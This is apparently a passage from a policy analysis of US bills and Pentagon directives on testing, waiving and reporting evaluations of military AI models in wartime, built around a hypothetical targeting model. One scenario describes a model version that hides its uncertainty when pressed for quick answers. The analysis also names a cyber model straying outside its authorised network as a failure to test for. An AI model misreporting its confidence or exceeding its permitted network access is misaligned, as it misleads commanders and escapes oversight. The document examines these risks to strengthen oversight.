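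Section 1533 never applied to the model, because the model has fewer than 500 users. Even if Congress had removed the 500-user threshold, the Pentagon would have until January 2028 to assess the new version and could use it in the meantime.

S. 4656 requires a senior official's written approval for targeting tools, but the Pentagon could treat the new version as an update to a tool it has already approved. Even if the official insisted on a new approval, the bill requires testing only "as appropriate to the application", so the official could decide that half an evaluation is appropriate in a war. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress within 48 hours of deployment only if the tool were the first in its category, and it would already have sent that notice for the old version.

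The Senate committee's text might not cover a targeting model. If it did, and kept the Coons-Reed bill's three-year verification, officials could call the new version a "substantially similar variant" of the old one. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee did not say whether the directive's existing waiver would survive. In an emergency, the department's lawyers would probably argue that it did.

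Suppose the air force installs the same model in a drone that selects its own targets. Directive 3000.09 applies because the drone is a weapon. The deputy secretary waives the review on the first day, and the department has until 1 October to tell Congress. If this war lasted as long as the one with Iran, the notice could arrive nine days before the ceasefire. Senator Kelly's bill would be the hardest to get around, because DOT&E would have to test the drone again after a significant update and could refuse to approve it. The bill's effect would depend on whether officials called the update significant and whether the office had enough people to retest the drone in time.

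On 13 September, the supplier finishes the remaining tests and finds that the new version sometimes hides its uncertainty when users press it for quick answers. Under S. 4656, the company must report this by 20 September, and the Armed Services Committees should know by 27 September. If the company judged the behaviour an acute risk, the Senate committee's version would bring those dates forward to 16 and 23 September. These duties have no wartime exception and don't depend on the official who approved the model admitting a mistake. But S. 4656 doesn't require the supplier to finish the tests, and a report would not take the model out of use.

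The House programme could do that only if the designated official called for a department-wide response. The official would be under great pressure to call the problem local instead.

The commander's request has some merit. If the new version finds launchers that the old one misses, waiting could lead to deaths, and the completed half of the evaluation does count as evidence. The analysts could run both versions for two weeks and have a person examine every case in which they disagree. That would give the commander most of the benefit immediately and show the testers where to look. None of the proposed rules requires officials to consider such a limited deployment before granting an exception.

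### Features that would help a rule last

Agreeing on a short set of essential tests in advance would help most, because it would leave the least to decide during a war. Testers could choose a few for each type of system, such as checking whether a targeting model misreports its confidence or whether a cyber model stays inside its authorised network, and automate them so that they take two days rather than two months. A commander is much more likely to wait two days. However, the short list could become the whole evaluation in peacetime too. Like any standard test, it would also have to keep changing.

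A waiver should postpone the remaining tests rather than cancel them. The department could deploy the model, finish the evaluation within 30 days and return to the old version if the new one fails. It would have to keep the old version running so that it could switch back.

Waivers should also expire fairly soon. NSPM-11 limits its contract waivers to a year, which is far too long for a model that a supplier replaces every three months. A limit of 60 or 90 days would suit frontier models better. Expiry alone is weak protection, though, because officials can renew waivers routinely. Presidents have renewed the 1979 national emergency over Iran every year for decades. Renewal should require new evidence, such as the finished test results or a log of the model's errors in use.

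Expiry dates are riskier for the rules themselves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could lapse after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit them and correct what had not worked. This would keep the rules up to date in a quiet period, but if the defence bill were late during a war, they could lapse just when the Pentagon needed them most. Congress could instead require a review after two years and leave the rules in force until it replaced them.

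Requiring a named official to sign a decision makes it harder for a committee to obscure who was responsible. Moving authority over the drug waiver from an agency commissioner to the president probably made the waiver less attractive for this reason. The president can't personally study every model update, but the deputy secretary could sign waivers for the most dangerous systems. S. 4656 would let any Under Secretary, including the research chief, approve a deployment. A second signature from an official who does not run an adoption programme would be a better safeguard and would take minutes.

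Notice to Congress works better when it doesn't depend on someone remembering to send it. The department could report the number of waivers in force every month, even when it is zero, so that a missing report would be obvious. Today Congress can't tell a month without waivers from a month in which nobody disclosed one. The notice should also cover extensions, as Basumallik and colleagues propose for Section 1061.

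Duties on suppliers may last best in a war, because the company's safety staff are outside the chain of command and can keep testing during the fighting. A contract could require them to complete any evaluation that a waiver interrupted. These duties still depend on the government's goodwill, since a company that fears losing its contract may test less thoroughly. For the ministry's own cyber model, DOT&E or an outside reviewer would have to continue the tests.

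### Whether a rule needs an exit

Military officials can reasonably reply that a rule with no exceptions won't protect anyone, because commanders will ignore it when lives are at stake. Under the 30-day certificate in S. 4656, for example, few defence secretaries would wait a month to switch on a new interceptor that was ready while drones were attacking a base. Pressure for faster approval of these weapons is already strong. In October a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). By November Hegseth had reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Once officials have broken a rule for a good reason, they will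 also find it easier to break it without one.

This argument justifies waiving any duty that takes time, including a long evaluation or a vote in Congress. It doesn't apply to duties that take a commander almost no time, such as keeping automatic logs, recording who approved a model or letting the supplier report a fault. Congress could allow waivers for the first group and prohibit them for the second. Officials might still break the rules in the second group, but they could not plausibly claim that the enemy forced them to.

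Commanders also have reasons to keep some tests in a crisis. In his June letter, Gallego warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could kill American or allied troops, or lead a host country to close its bases and airspace to American forces. An enemy that knew of a weakness in the weapon might deliberately cause such an accident.
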